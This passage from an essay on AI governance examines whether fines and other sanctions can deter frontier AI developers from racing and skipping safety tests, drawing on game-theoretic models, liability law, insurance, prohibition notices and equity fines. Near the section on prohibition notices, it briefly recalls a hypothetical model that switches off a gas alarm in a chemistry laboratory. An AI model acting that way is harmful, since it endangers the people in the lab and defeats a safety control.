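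In the industry's main commitment of 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. Each company promised internal controls to monitor its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not mention the speed of development, but the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

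Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. This follows almost directly from the model's design, since its developers choose only their speed and the accord does not affect that choice. If audits made every developer raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to 54%. The drop would be larger, but developers respond to the lower risk by racing faster, raising capability research from 50% to 75%.

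The accord could still help fines work, though Gan's model does not include this effect. An outside auditor who notices a skipped test leaves a record of it. The companies need not publish their audits, but a regulator that knows an audit exists knows to ask for it.

### Sanctions in evolutionary models

The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and colleagues have modelled AI races with sanctions. In their basic model, which goes back to *To regulate or not* (2019), two developers race towards a large prize over many rounds. In each round a developer either follows safety precautions, which cost money, or ignores them and moves $s$ times as fast. A developer that wins by ignoring them loses everything with probability $p_r$. Developers copy whichever strategy earns more, and the model is used to find which one spreads.

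*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) divides the possible races into three regions. The figures in brackets are for cases where unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development.

- If $p_r$ is above $1 - 1/(3s)$ (78%), safe development spreads without any help.
- If $p_r$ is between $1 - 1/s$ and $1 - 1/(3s)$ (33% to 78%), both developers would be better off safe, but unsafe development spreads.
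- If $p_r$ is below $1 - 1/s$ (33%), both developers do better by taking the risk.

Punishment in this model is not a regulator's fine. A safe developer slows down an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share knowledge, and slows itself in the process. If both lose the same amount of speed $a$, the prize is large and the race is long, the paper's condition for safe, punishing developers to displace unsafe ones comes to roughly

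$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s - 2a}$$

With $s = 1.5$ and no punishment, safe development wins only if the risk exceeds 78%. Punishment that cuts the unsafe developer's speed by a third ($a = 0.5$) lowers this threshold to 71%, and a cut of two thirds lowers it to 60%. If punishment stops the unsafe developer completely, the threshold is 33%, and safe development wins throughout the middle region.

Strong punishment does harm in the third region. When it burdens the punisher little and slows the offender a lot, safe developers win even though both sides would have gained more by taking the risk. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. But the model counts only the developers' payoffs, and in the model a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. If a disaster can also hurt other people, punishment does harm in a smaller region.

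The closest thing to a turnover-linked fine in this work is a short remark near the end of the 2020 paper that the results stay the same if the authorities sometimes catch an unsafe developer and take everything it earned in that round. With the paper's usual numbers, the prize is 10,000, and an unsafe developer facing a safe one earns 2.4 a round from its current products. Over the 67 or so rounds it needs to finish, that adds up to 160, or 1.6% of the prize. A penalty based on current sales can therefore take all of them and still leave the race unchanged. Slowing the developer down works better because winning the prize depends on speed.

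Regulators also have to know which region they are in, and for a new technology they usually don't. For this reason, an overview of this research, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), concludes that simple sanctions cannot fully solve the problem. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes punishing only broken promises. Two developers can agree beforehand to be safe, and a rival or an outside institution punishes whichever breaks the agreement. A developer that made no promise stays free to take risks. In the simulations, this reduces unsafe development in the middle region more than punishment alone does, without suppressing useful risk-taking in the third region.

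In the model, a developer that refuses to promise is worse off, because most of the developers willing to commit then stop taking precautions when competing with it. Real developers can refuse, or promise little, with almost no consequence, as they can under California's S.B. 53. Signatories of the White House accord did make a promise, but nobody can fine them for breaking it.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

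A rule can also make products less safe by putting the duty on the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general model and a specialist company that adapts it, say for hospitals. Both invest in safety and performance, and they share the revenue. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both, with penalties strict enough that they comply or leave the market.

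Suppose that without any rule the developer brings safety up to 6 and the specialist adds 4, making 10. The regulator then requires the specialist to reach 9. The developer now knows that the specialist must get to 9 whatever happens, so it saves money by stopping at 4 and leaves the specialist to make up the difference. The product ends up at 9 instead of 10. (The figures are invented; the mechanism is the one in the paper.)

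A safety rule can lower safety only when the level it requires is at or below what the market would have reached anyway. This can happen when the rule targets the specialist alone or both companies, but not when it targets the developer alone. Laufer and colleagues prove the result for a broad class of cost functions under which both companies would have invested something in safety and performance without regulation. A strong enough rule for both companies can raise safety and leave both better off, because each can invest without worrying that the other will invest too little.

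A larger fine would not fix this, because the model already assumes that penalties work. It would only hold the specialist more firmly to a requirement that is too low.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a similar model but finds no such backfiring: minimum standards raise safety investment, though strict ones cut profits and might drive the developer out of the market. In Tsoy's model, several competing specialists bargain with the developer over fees, and the benefit of safety spending depends on how accidents become rarer as an AI system gets more safety training. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result concerns faults such as bad advice from a chatbot.

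The two models disagree, so we cannot tell from them how common backfiring is. Both give some support to placing duties on the developer itself, as the AI Act does with the duty to evaluate the most capable models.

### The whole prize and the extra gain

A developer that follows the rules can still win the race, so by complying it gives up only the amount by which a breach would have improved its prospects. Pessimists about fines often compare the fine with the whole prize instead, arguing that a company chasing a trillion-dollar market will not care about a few hundred million dollars.

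In Gan's contest, a four-month lead over two equally advanced rivals raises a developer's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 40%. A breach that produces this lead is therefore worth an extra 7% of the prize on average, and an expected penalty of that size would cancel the gain.

Suppose that a safeguard takes four months, and that a developer with a turnover of $20 billion is thinking of skipping it. The AI Act's 3% cap gives a maximum fine of $0.6 billion, and the developer thinks it has an even chance of paying it. The expected penalty is $300 million. Spread over four months, that deters the breach only if a month's lead is worth less than $75 million. In general, the break-even value of a month's lead is

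$$v = \frac{p \times F \times d}{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of months saved and $p$, $F$ and $d$ are the chance, size and delay discount of the fine. The table leaves out the discount for delay, which would lower every figure.

| Chance of a $0.6 billion fine | Skipping one month | Skipping four months | Skipping twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $120 million | $30 million | $10 million |
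| 50% | $300 million | $75 million | $25 million |
| 90% | $540 million | $135 million | $45 million |

The cap on fines does least to deter developers from skipping the longest safeguards, which may well be the most thorough. Once a developer expects the maximum fine for skipping one month of testing, skipping another three does not increase the fine. A penalty for each month of lead gained would avoid this problem.

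Whether the $75 million break-even value is large depends on the prize. With a 7% improvement in its odds, the developer would comply only if the prize were worth less than about $4.3 billion. In the earlier invented case, launching one month early brought in $980 million, about 13 times the break-even value. At $980 million a month, an even chance of a fine would deter a four-month shortcut only if the fine were above $7.8 billion, or 39% of the developer's turnover. The optimists are right about which gain to count, but a fine capped at 3% of turnover deters the developer only if that gain is small.

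Supporters of fines also argue that a rule binding every rival removes the fear of falling behind. Whether a fine achieves this can depend on what each developer expects its rival to do. Suppose the expected fine for skipping a four-month safeguard is $300 million. Each month of lead is worth only $50 million, because customers will wait a little for a competing product, but each month of lag costs $300 million, because after a while they stop waiting. If a developer expects its rival to comply, skipping the safeguard would gain it $200 million, which is less than the fine, so it complies too. If it expects its rival to skip, complying would cost it $1.2 billion, so it skips as well.

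Some experimental evidence supports the idea that lagging matters more than leading. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired more than 300 people in a repeated game. A safe move advanced a player one step. An unsafe move advanced the player one and a half steps and earned more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. Seeing the opponent make an unsafe move nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe move in the next round. Players took more risks when they were behind and fewer when they were ahead.

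The same experiment offers little support for penalties. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe move. The researchers had preregistered a hypothesis about this comparison, and the data did not support it. The findings about rivals came from later exploration of the data, and the one about position was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. Players in a short game may also behave differently from a company's board.

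In Gan's contest, by contrast, a developer has about as much to gain by getting ahead as it has to lose by falling behind. Falling four months behind two rivals lowers its chance of winning the prize by 6 percentage points, and getting four months ahead of them raises it by 7. If real markets work like that, a rule that binds every developer still leaves each one with nearly the full temptation to break it.

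### Decisive leads, foreign rivals and doubt

The extra gain from a lead gets closer to the value of the whole prize as the market gets closer to winner-takes-all. If $\kappa$ in Gan's scenario is twice as high, a four-month lead raises the chance of winning by 14 percentage points instead of 7. If the first developer to arrive always wins, a one-day lead over two level rivals raises the chance of winning from a third to certainty, so the extra gain is two thirds of the prize. No fine based on sales could match that. Racing is much easier to deter when customers can readily switch to another developer later.

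The usual objection in Washington is that fines would not reach Chinese rivals. Under the AI Act, the EU can fine Chinese and American developers that sell models there, but not companies that stay out of its market. An American rule would have the same gap. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at roughly four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from learning from American models. Slowing American developers would therefore also slow Chinese ones for a while.

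In Gan's scenario, a common rule would need a delay of much more than a year. With a delay of at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 47%, rather than to 6%. On these invented figures, a purely American rule would still be worth having, but foreign competition would take away more than half of its benefit.

Doubt about enforcement may be the hardest of the three problems to fix with a larger fine. In the example where falling behind hurts a developer more than getting ahead helps it, a developer with a 50% chance of being fined for breaking the rules complies only if it is more than 90% sure that its rival will. If the fine were certain, it would need to be only 60% sure. Better detection therefore raises the developer's own expected penalty and makes it more confident that its rival will comply. The Commission's first months of enforcement gave leaders little reason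 for such confidence.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. A disaster would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can slow down without any rule. At intermediate risk, racing and slowing down are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. A modest fine might then be enough to slow both firms if it convinced each that the other would slow down.

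The risk of disaster has to be high before firms slow down for their own sake, because they count only their own lost profits. If both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year when they race and by 10% when they keep pace with safety, they are jointly better off slowing down only when racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to about 10% a year.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can keep its newest model in-house for some months can build a larger lead before its rival finds out, so it gains more by cheating the longer the delay. Armstrong and colleagues found almost the reverse, that teams which know one another's capabilities take more risks. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot react, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and respond. Real developers can respond, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide here, and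 its result supports rules that make companies disclose what their internal models can do.

Fines also come late in a race of this kind. A case as slow as the Commission's first under the Digital Services Act would last longer than Gan's 18-month takeoff period. A developer that won the prize by breaking the rule could then pay the fine out of its winnings.

### Developers asking for binding rules

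In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google's AI laboratory and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the American government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing development. OpenAI called for binding national regulation the same month, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

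These calls fit the models. A developer that believes its rivals will not follow has little to gain from slowing down alone, so it may sincerely want a rule that binds all of them. Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh suspect that companies already in front want regulation to protect their profits. A company could have both motives, and the AI Act's fixed €15 million alternative does weigh more heavily on newcomers.

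The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Amodei had proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company would make fines a stronger deterrent by raising the chance of catching a breach. In the worked case, raising that chance from 50% to 90% lifts the break-even value of a month's lead from $75 million to $135 million.

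A binding rule also needs a penalty for breaking it, and the weaker the monitoring, the heavier the penalty has to be. The AI Futures Project suggests that if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties, interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough to check how companies use their computing power, though it would still prefer auditors inside the companies. One of its proposals would make developers spend at least 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. An auditor can check the first share without judging whether a safety test was careful, so a breach would be much easier to prove than under the AI Act.

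A developer that wants a binding rule to hold needs its rivals to face a penalty large enough to deter them, and it would have to face the same penalty itself. Its support for binding rules is therefore more convincing if it also supports a specific, severe penalty.

Developers that coordinate without a law requiring it take a legal risk. Gan notes that the accord's regular meetings between competitors may raise antitrust concerns, although under American guidance joint standard-setting is assessed case by case. Agreements between rivals to hold back new products may also breach European competition law, which caps fines at 10% of turnover. In principle, developers that agreed to slow down could therefore face a higher maximum fine in Europe than a developer that skipped its safety tests.

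## Harm larger than the firm, and sanctions other than fines

A fine deters a firm only up to the amount the firm can pay. A firm is judgment-proof when the harm it causes exceeds its assets, and Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such firms have less reason to take care. Someone with $30,000 who faces a bill of $100,000 will behave as though the bill were $30,000. An electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the utility can lose at most $100 million.

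### Harm a hundred times the firm's assets

Suppose a firm with assets of £50 million does work that carries a 2% chance of an accident costing £5 billion, and each £1 million it spends on precautions halves the remaining chance. The first million saves the public £50 million on average. The firm can lose no more than its £50 million, so the first million saves it only £500,000 on average, and it spends nothing.

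In general, a firm that cares only about average outcomes chooses its spending on precautions, $x$, to minimise

$$x + q(x) \times \min(A, H)$$

where $q(x)$ is the chance of an accident, $A$ the firm's assets and $H$ the harm. For the public, the right amount minimises $x + q(x) \times H$. Here that means six million pounds, since the sixth million still saves £1.6 million of expected harm and the seventh would save less than it costs. The chance of an accident would then be about 0.03%.

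Shavell also compared two legal rules. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. The firm in the example would need assets of £3.2 billion before it spent the full £6 million on safety. Under a negligence rule, a firm owes nothing if it has taken proper care, which here means spending the full £6 million, and a firm with a little over £1.6 billion would do so. A clear standard can therefore persuade poorer firms to take full care than strict liability can. A firm with £50 million would still ignore the standard, because it expects to lose £1 million by doing so and £6 million by meeting it.

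Whether frontier developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considers whether they could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could. Smaller developers would probably go bankrupt, while OpenAI and Anthropic might survive if their investors put in more money.

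Trout was writing about finances in mid-2025, when Anthropic's valuation was about $60 billion. It is now about $2 trillion, so a $20 billion bill would be 1% of its valuation. But much of a developer's value lies in its staff, who can leave, and in its models, which investors might value less after a disaster. The worst disasters would cost more than any of these companies could pay. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Ben Gil Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, which is eight times Anthropic's valuation.

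### The deterrence trap

A fine for a breach has the same limit when the chance of paying it is low. Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, called this the "deterrence trap". His example is a company with $10 million of wealth that can gain $1 million from a crime. If the chance of being caught is 8%, the fine has to reach $12.5 million for the expected penalty to match the gain, which is more than the company has. With delay included, the largest gain that a fine can deter is $p \times d \times W$, where $p$ is the chance of paying, $d$ is the discount for delay and $W$ is everything the firm can pay.

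Coffee expected the deterrence trap to arise more often with safety and environmental crimes than with price-fixing. A price-fixing conspiracy usually involves many companies, any of which may reveal it. A safety breach can stay inside one company, and people exposed to a toxic product may never learn of it. Loans or instalments would not help much either, since few banks want to lend a newly convicted company money to pay a fine.

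Judges usually fine a firm far less than all it has, because a larger fine would also hurt its workers, customers and suppliers. After an explosion at a Glasgow plastics factory in 2004 killed nine people and injured 33, the court fined the two companies responsible a total of £400,000. *Equity fines for corporate crime*, an Australian article on a remedy that Coffee proposed, quotes the judge, who accepted that a fine the firm could survive reflected neither the harm the firm did nor what it gained.

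For the largest developers, the legal cap still limits fines more than ability to pay does. OpenAI ended 2025 with about $25 billion in cash. With the one-in-five chance of a fine and three-year delay used in earlier examples, a fine that took all of that cash would deter gains of up to $3.3 billion, while a fine at the 3% cap would deter gains of up to $52 million. Legislators could therefore raise the cap a long way before OpenAI's ability to pay became the limit. For a start-up with four months' cash left, ability to pay is already the limit.

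### After a catastrophe

A penalty imposed after the harm can be enforced only if the courts still work and the firm still exists. Suppose a launch carries a 10% chance of an ordinary accident, for which the developer would pay in full, and a 1% chance of a disaster that ends both the company and the legal system around it. Only the ordinary accident adds to the developer's expected legal costs. Raising the statutory fine for the disaster from a billion dollars to a trillion would not change those costs, because the fine could not be collected.

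Such a disaster would destroy the developer's business and might kill its managers, which gives them a stronger reason to be careful than any fine. But they weigh only their own losses, and not the losses of everyone else who would be harmed.

Even if the courts still functioned after a disaster, the developer might not face a ruinous penalty. Friedman argues that it could be a mistake to let a developer fail if it is the one best placed to prevent further harm, or if a less scrupulous company might acquire its staff and models. A developer that understood this could expect the government to keep it in business.

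### Punishing the risk before the harm

The best answer to both problems is to punish a firm for the missing precaution instead of the accident, as English safety law does, while the firm is still solvent. In the example, the fine then has to outweigh only the £6 million the firm saved, not the £5 billion of damage it risked. If the firm pays three years later, the value of the fine falls by a fifth, and a fine of the firm's entire £50 million deters as long as the chance of paying is above 15%.

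An English court would rarely take everything the firm has. If the firm's turnover is also £50 million, the highest figure in the guideline's tables is £10 million. The judge would add the £6 million the firm saved and take off a third for an early guilty plea, which leaves £10.7 million. A fine of that size deters only if the chance of paying it is above 70%.

This makes inspectors far more important than judges. Suppose inspectors visit one site in ten each year and recognise the missing precaution on half of those visits. They catch 5% of such breaches a year, or 14% over three years, which is slightly too few to deter the firm even if the fine takes everything it has. For the £10.7 million fine to deter it, they would have to catch a third of such breaches every year.

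Regulators also have to prove the breach without an accident as evidence, which is far easier when a machine has no guard than when a developer has tested its model carelessly for dangerous capabilities. If a precaution delays a launch, the fine has to outweigh the developer's lost lead over competitors as well as the cost of the precaution.

Shavell also noted that a firm that obeys direct safety rules pays nothing for the risk that remains. In the example, that risk is valued at £1.6 million, so a firm that earns £1 million from the work will carry on even though the public would be better off if it stopped.

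### Charging for the disaster in advance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to make developers pay for risking disasters whose damages they could never afford. When an AI system does modest harm in a way that could have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the disaster the system risked causing.

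Suppose an unsafe system causes a hundred small accidents for every disaster costing £5 billion. If the developer pays an extra £50 million for each small accident, it will, on average, have paid £5 billion by the time a disaster happens. The deterrence condition then includes a much larger chance of a bill the developer can pay, instead of a tiny chance of one it can't.

The court would have to estimate how many small accidents occur for each disaster when no disaster has happened, and expert witnesses could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. A developer could also fix the faults behind the small accidents but not the dangerous one, which would lower its damages without making a disaster much less likely. The law also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court indicated that they should rarely exceed a single-digit multiple of the ordinary damages,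 but an accident that did £1 million of harm would need a multiple of 50. English courts award punitive damages only in a few narrow kinds of case.

Friedman proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the harm, the other frontier developers should cover the rest, much as American insurers do when one of them fails. Each would pay in proportion to its own riskiness, which a formula would estimate from computing power, model size and AI revenue.

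In the example, four rivals sharing the unpaid £4.95 billion equally would owe about £1.24 billion each. With a 2% chance of an accident, each rival's expected cost is roughly £25 million. If the careless firm spent its first £1 million on precautions, that expected cost would fall by £12 million, so any one rival would gain even if it paid the £1 million itself. Friedman expects rivals in this position to monitor one another, share safety tools and agree on outside audits, with an exemption from antitrust law if necessary.

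One objection is that a firm will take more risks if others pay for its mistakes. Friedman replies that others would pay only after the firm had lost everything, so it would be no better off than under today's law. This answers the objection, but his reluctance to let an important developer fail weakens the answer.

Secrecy seems a bigger problem. Rivals can put pressure on a firm only about risks they can see, and developers hide their unreleased models from each other most of all. The scheme would also make careful developers pay for harm done by a reckless one, while foreign developers outside the law paid nothing. An AI catastrophe would probably also make the rivals' share prices collapse, just when they had to pay. Friedman concedes that the scheme depends on ordinary liability law, because if courts rarely find developers liable, there is rarely any excess to share.

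### Compulsory insurance

A duty to insure replaces an unlikely bill that a firm could not pay with a yearly premium. For the firm in the example, an actuarially fair premium for the full £5 billion would be £100 million without precautions, twice what the firm owns. After £6 million of precautions, the premium falls to £1.6 million. The firm has to take the precautions or close, so it can no longer ignore harm larger than its assets.

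Requiring insurance works only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. Otherwise careful and careless firms pay the same premium, and neither has a reason to spend on safety. Shavell showed that a duty to insure can then make firms less careful than they would be with their own assets at stake. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such a duty can also keep poorer firms from doing worthwhile work.

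Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, collected cases in which insurers had made an industry safer or failed to. Insurers did most good under these conditions:

- The firm otherwise has too little reason to take care, above all against rare catastrophes that hurt people who aren't its customers.
- The insurer has a large sum at stake with each policyholder, so that close study of each one pays.
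- The insurer specialises in the industry, or is a mutual, which means that the firms it insures own it.
- Few insurers compete, so one that pays for safety research keeps most of the benefit.
- Liability is clear and strict, so that the insurer saves more by preventing accidents than by hiring lawyers.

American Nuclear Insurers meets most of these conditions. It covers only the nuclear industry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts each premium to what it finds. Cybersecurity insurers, by contrast, have hired lawyers for their clients, and those lawyers have buried damaging information about what went wrong. Evidence on compulsory cover is encouraging but comes from quite different industries. Trout cites the economist Judson Boomhower, who studied Texas oil and gas producers and found that a similar insurance requirement drove out some small firms and improved the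 environmental record.

Trout recommends a narrow insurance duty for frontier AI. One specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, would cover a few major developers against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Developers could not meet the duty by insuring themselves through a subsidiary.

The main objection is that cover stops at $20 billion, so the premium gives a developer no reason to prevent the rest of a $2 trillion disaster. Trout accepts that insurance would do little about the judgment-proof problem at the largest developers, but expects it to help by correcting founders' overconfidence and funding safety research that no single company would pay for.

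Pricing is the other difficulty. Insurers have coped fairly well with rare risks they knew about, such as nuclear accidents, and badly with ones they had not imagined, such as the attacks of September 2001 or the long business closures of the pandemic. Trout replies that markets and governments didn't foresee those either, which is true but doesn't make a premium for an AI catastrophe more accurate. An insurer owned by the developers might also be slow to impose a costly rule on all its owners.

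### Notices that stop the work

An order to stop a dangerous activity reduces $g$, the gain from the breach, without changing the fine. If a breach earns a firm $v$ a month and an inspector stops it after $t$ months, the firm gains $v \times t$, whether it has £50 million or nothing.

Under section 22 of the 1974 Act, an inspector who believes an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury can issue a prohibition notice without first proving a breach. The notice can take effect immediately, and an appeal doesn't suspend it unless the tribunal orders otherwise. Anyone who ignores it risks up to two years in prison. An improvement notice, under section 21, gives the firm a deadline to put a breach right, and an appeal does suspend it. HSE routinely uses both, although no notice seems to have concerned a frontier model.

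In the earlier example of a model that switches off the gas alarm in a chemistry laboratory, an inspector could shut the equipment down the same afternoon. A released model would be much harder to stop, because the inspector would have to link it to a risk of personal injury from the company's work, and copies might be running in data centres in several countries.

A firm that receives a notice also keeps whatever it gained before the inspector arrived. If notices were the only sanction, firms would do best to wait for one, so a fine is needed to cancel the gain from waiting. For example, a firm that puts off £6 million of precautions for three years, and earns 8% a year on the money in the meantime, saves about £1.2 million even if an inspection at the end is certain.

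Inspectors who act quickly also make mistakes. In 2013 inspectors issued a prohibition notice over corroded stairways on one of the oil company Chevron's offshore installations. Chevron then had the metal tested, and a tribunal concluded from the results that the stairways had been safe enough. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the tribunal was right to consider the later evidence. An AI developer could challenge a notice in the same way by running new tests on its model, and it would have the advantage of knowing the model far better than the inspector does.

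### Taking a model off the European market

Article 93 of the AI Act gives the Commission a comparable power over general-purpose models. It can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk when an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. By early December 2026 it had made no such request. The nearest precedent is Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, when, within weeks, OpenAI made the changes the regulator wanted.

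In the deterrence condition, withdrawal is a loss $L$ on top of any fine, with its own probability and a much shorter delay. The table estimates $L$ for a six-month withdrawal, using revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and two invented assumptions: the EU provides 20% of sales, and half of each sale is left after the cost of serving the customer.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sales a year at the third-quarter rate | $40 billion | $68 billion |
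| EU sales lost in six months | $4 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Profit lost on those sales | $2 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 3% cap on 2025 turnover | $392 million | $138 million |
| Lost profit as a multiple of the cap | 5 | 25 |
| EU share of sales at which the two are equal | 3.9% | 0.8% |

Losing the market for six months would cost either company far more than the largest possible fine, even if the EU's share of sales is much smaller than 20%. The gap narrows once the Commission can use 2026 turnover. Anthropic's cap then rises to about $1.5 billion, and the lost profit is a little over twice that. But the estimate leaves out customers who switch to a rival during those six months and never return, which may be the largest loss in a close race.

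The weak point of Article 93 is enforcement, because the penalty for ignoring a request is a fine under Article 101, with the same 3% cap. On these figures, OpenAI could refuse to withdraw its model, keep $2 billion of profit and pay a fine of at most $392 million. Open defiance is unlikely, since further fines could follow and business customers would be nervous about using a model that the Commission had ordered off the market. Still, a British manager who ignores a prohibition notice can go to prison, while Article 101 provides only for fines.

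Withdrawal also does little about some of the most dangerous uses of a model. It doesn't stop a developer from using the model in its own research or selling it in America. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them. Withdrawal would also hurt European companies that rely on the model, so developers may doubt that the Commission would cut off a tool used by millions of people because the developer skipped a test.

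### Prosecuting the people in charge

Coffee pointed out that the deterrence trap doesn't apply to individuals. A manager usually gains much less from a corporate crime than the company does, and the state can imprison a manager who can't pay a fine. Personal liability adds a second condition for deterrence. For the person who makes the decision, the chance of conviction multiplied by the resulting loss to them has to exceed their personal gain.

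Under section 37 of the 1974 Act, a director or manager is guilty of the company's offence if they consented to it or connived in it, or if it was due to their neglect. Courts have also jailed directors for manslaughter. In 1993 four teenagers drowned on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay run by an activity company, OLL. Two instructors had earlier written to its managing director, Peter Kite, to warn him about safety at the centre. He was sentenced to three years for manslaughter, which the Court of Appeal cut to two.

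OLL was a tiny company, and Kite had seen the warning himself. In a large company, responsibility is spread across many people. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing 193 people. The prosecution of P&O and several of its managers collapsed because prosecutors couldn't show that any one senior person was guilty. A frontier developer with hundreds of people working on each launch looks more like P&O than OLL.

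Pressure inside the company can also outweigh the threat of conviction. Coffee imagines a manager who regards a conviction as three times as bad as losing his job. If he has a 25% chance of being convicted for breaking the law and a 75% chance of being dismissed for refusing to, the two threats are equal. If the chance of conviction were slightly lower, he would break the law. Coffee therefore opposed prosecuting only individuals. He expected senior managers to sacrifice a subordinate and go on demanding the same results.

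His assumption that managers gain little from the crime doesn't fit the founders of AI companies. A founder who owns 2% of a company worth $1 trillion gains $200 million if a shortcut raises its value by 1%. Prison may still deter the founder, but a personal fine would have the same problems of size as a fine on the company.

Disqualification bars someone from running a company in Britain for up to 15 years. Courts use it mostly against directors of insolvent companies. It poses little threat to a frontier developer, because someone barred from running a London subsidiary could still run the parent in San Francisco. The AI Act's fines for model providers don't apply to individual managers.

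### Fines paid in shares

Coffee proposed the equity fine as a way out of the deterrence trap. The court orders the company to issue new shares to a fund for victims of crime, which sells them. If a company has nine million shares and issues another million, the fund owns a tenth of it and every existing shareholder's stake shrinks by a tenth. The company keeps its cash, so it doesn't need to lay off staff or raise prices to pay the fine.

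A share price reflects expected future profits, so a fine paid in shares can draw on those profits, which a cash fine can't do. Coffee thought this would matter most for young companies with high expected profits and little cash, which fairly describes many AI developers. He suggested fines of 1% of a company's shares for a first conviction, 5% for a second and 20% for a third.

Let $V$ be the company's value without the breach and $s$ the share of the company that the fund receives. The breach raises the value to $V + g$, and the owners expect to keep $1 - ps$ of that, so they lose by the breach if

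$$g < \frac{p\,s\,V}{1 - p\,s}$$

For Anthropic, valued at $2 trillion, a one-in-five chance of a fine of 1% of the company deters gains of up to about $4 billion, compared with about $18 million under the AI Act's cap on 2025 turnover. Delay also matters less, because 1% of the company in three years includes whatever value the breach added. Of all the monetary penalties, this one comes closest to rising with the value of winning a race.

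No country appears to have adopted the equity fine. A law reform commission in New South Wales rejected the idea in 2003. Bill Wilson, a member of the Scottish Parliament, took it up after the Glasgow explosion. According to SHP Online's *Equity fines mooted as fairer penalty for safety breaches*, his plan would have made publicly quoted companies issue and sell new shares and pay the proceeds to the courts. The *Criminal Sentencing (Equity Fines) (Scotland) Bill* (2010) was introduced in the Scottish Parliament in June and withdrawn in November.

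The Australian commission thought the fine would punish innocent shareholders who have no power over the company. *Equity fines for corporate crime* replies that shareholders profit from the breach and accept the risk when they buy, and that a handful of large owners usually control a company. This reply is weaker for companies such as Alphabet and Meta, whose founders hold most of the votes. Coffee hoped that a large block of shares on the market would make managers fear a takeover, but founders with a majority of the votes can block one.

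A fine paid in shares also works badly for companies whose shares aren't publicly traded, which still include OpenAI. A government fund that owned part of a developer would profit if the developer raced ahead. The Scottish plan addressed this objection by requiring the shares to be sold within about two years.

Ordinary employees who hold shares, as many AI researchers do, would also lose money. That might be an advantage, because an engineer whose savings would shrink after a conviction has more reason to insist on the test. But if the company has already skipped it, the engineer also has more reason to keep quiet.

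Coffee's later work is more pessimistic about corporate punishment in general. *Crime and the Corporation* (Coffee, 2022) argues that criminal liability could deter companies but "today it largely fails", because American prosecutors make deals to defer or drop charges and judges give generous credit for compliance programmes that didn't work. A new kind of fine would be open to the same bargaining.

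### Permission by another route

Some of these orders bring an enforcement-only regime close to a permissioning one. Once the Commission has had a model withdrawn, the developer needs the Commission's agreement to return it to the market, and a firm under a prohibition notice can't restart work until it has removed the danger. The threat of an order can have the same effect. A developer that stands to lose billions of dollars may informally ask the AI Office before a launch whether it has objections. If the developer waits for the answer, the Office is in effect approving launches.

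Developers could fairly complain that an informal conversation, unlike a licensing law, doesn't set out what they must show or how long the regulator has to decide. Supporters could answer that the orders apply only to developers whose models have already caused concern, leaving others free to launch.

The two regimes still differ when the regulator is short of staff or evidence, because an offshore operator has to wait for approval while an AI model stays on sale.
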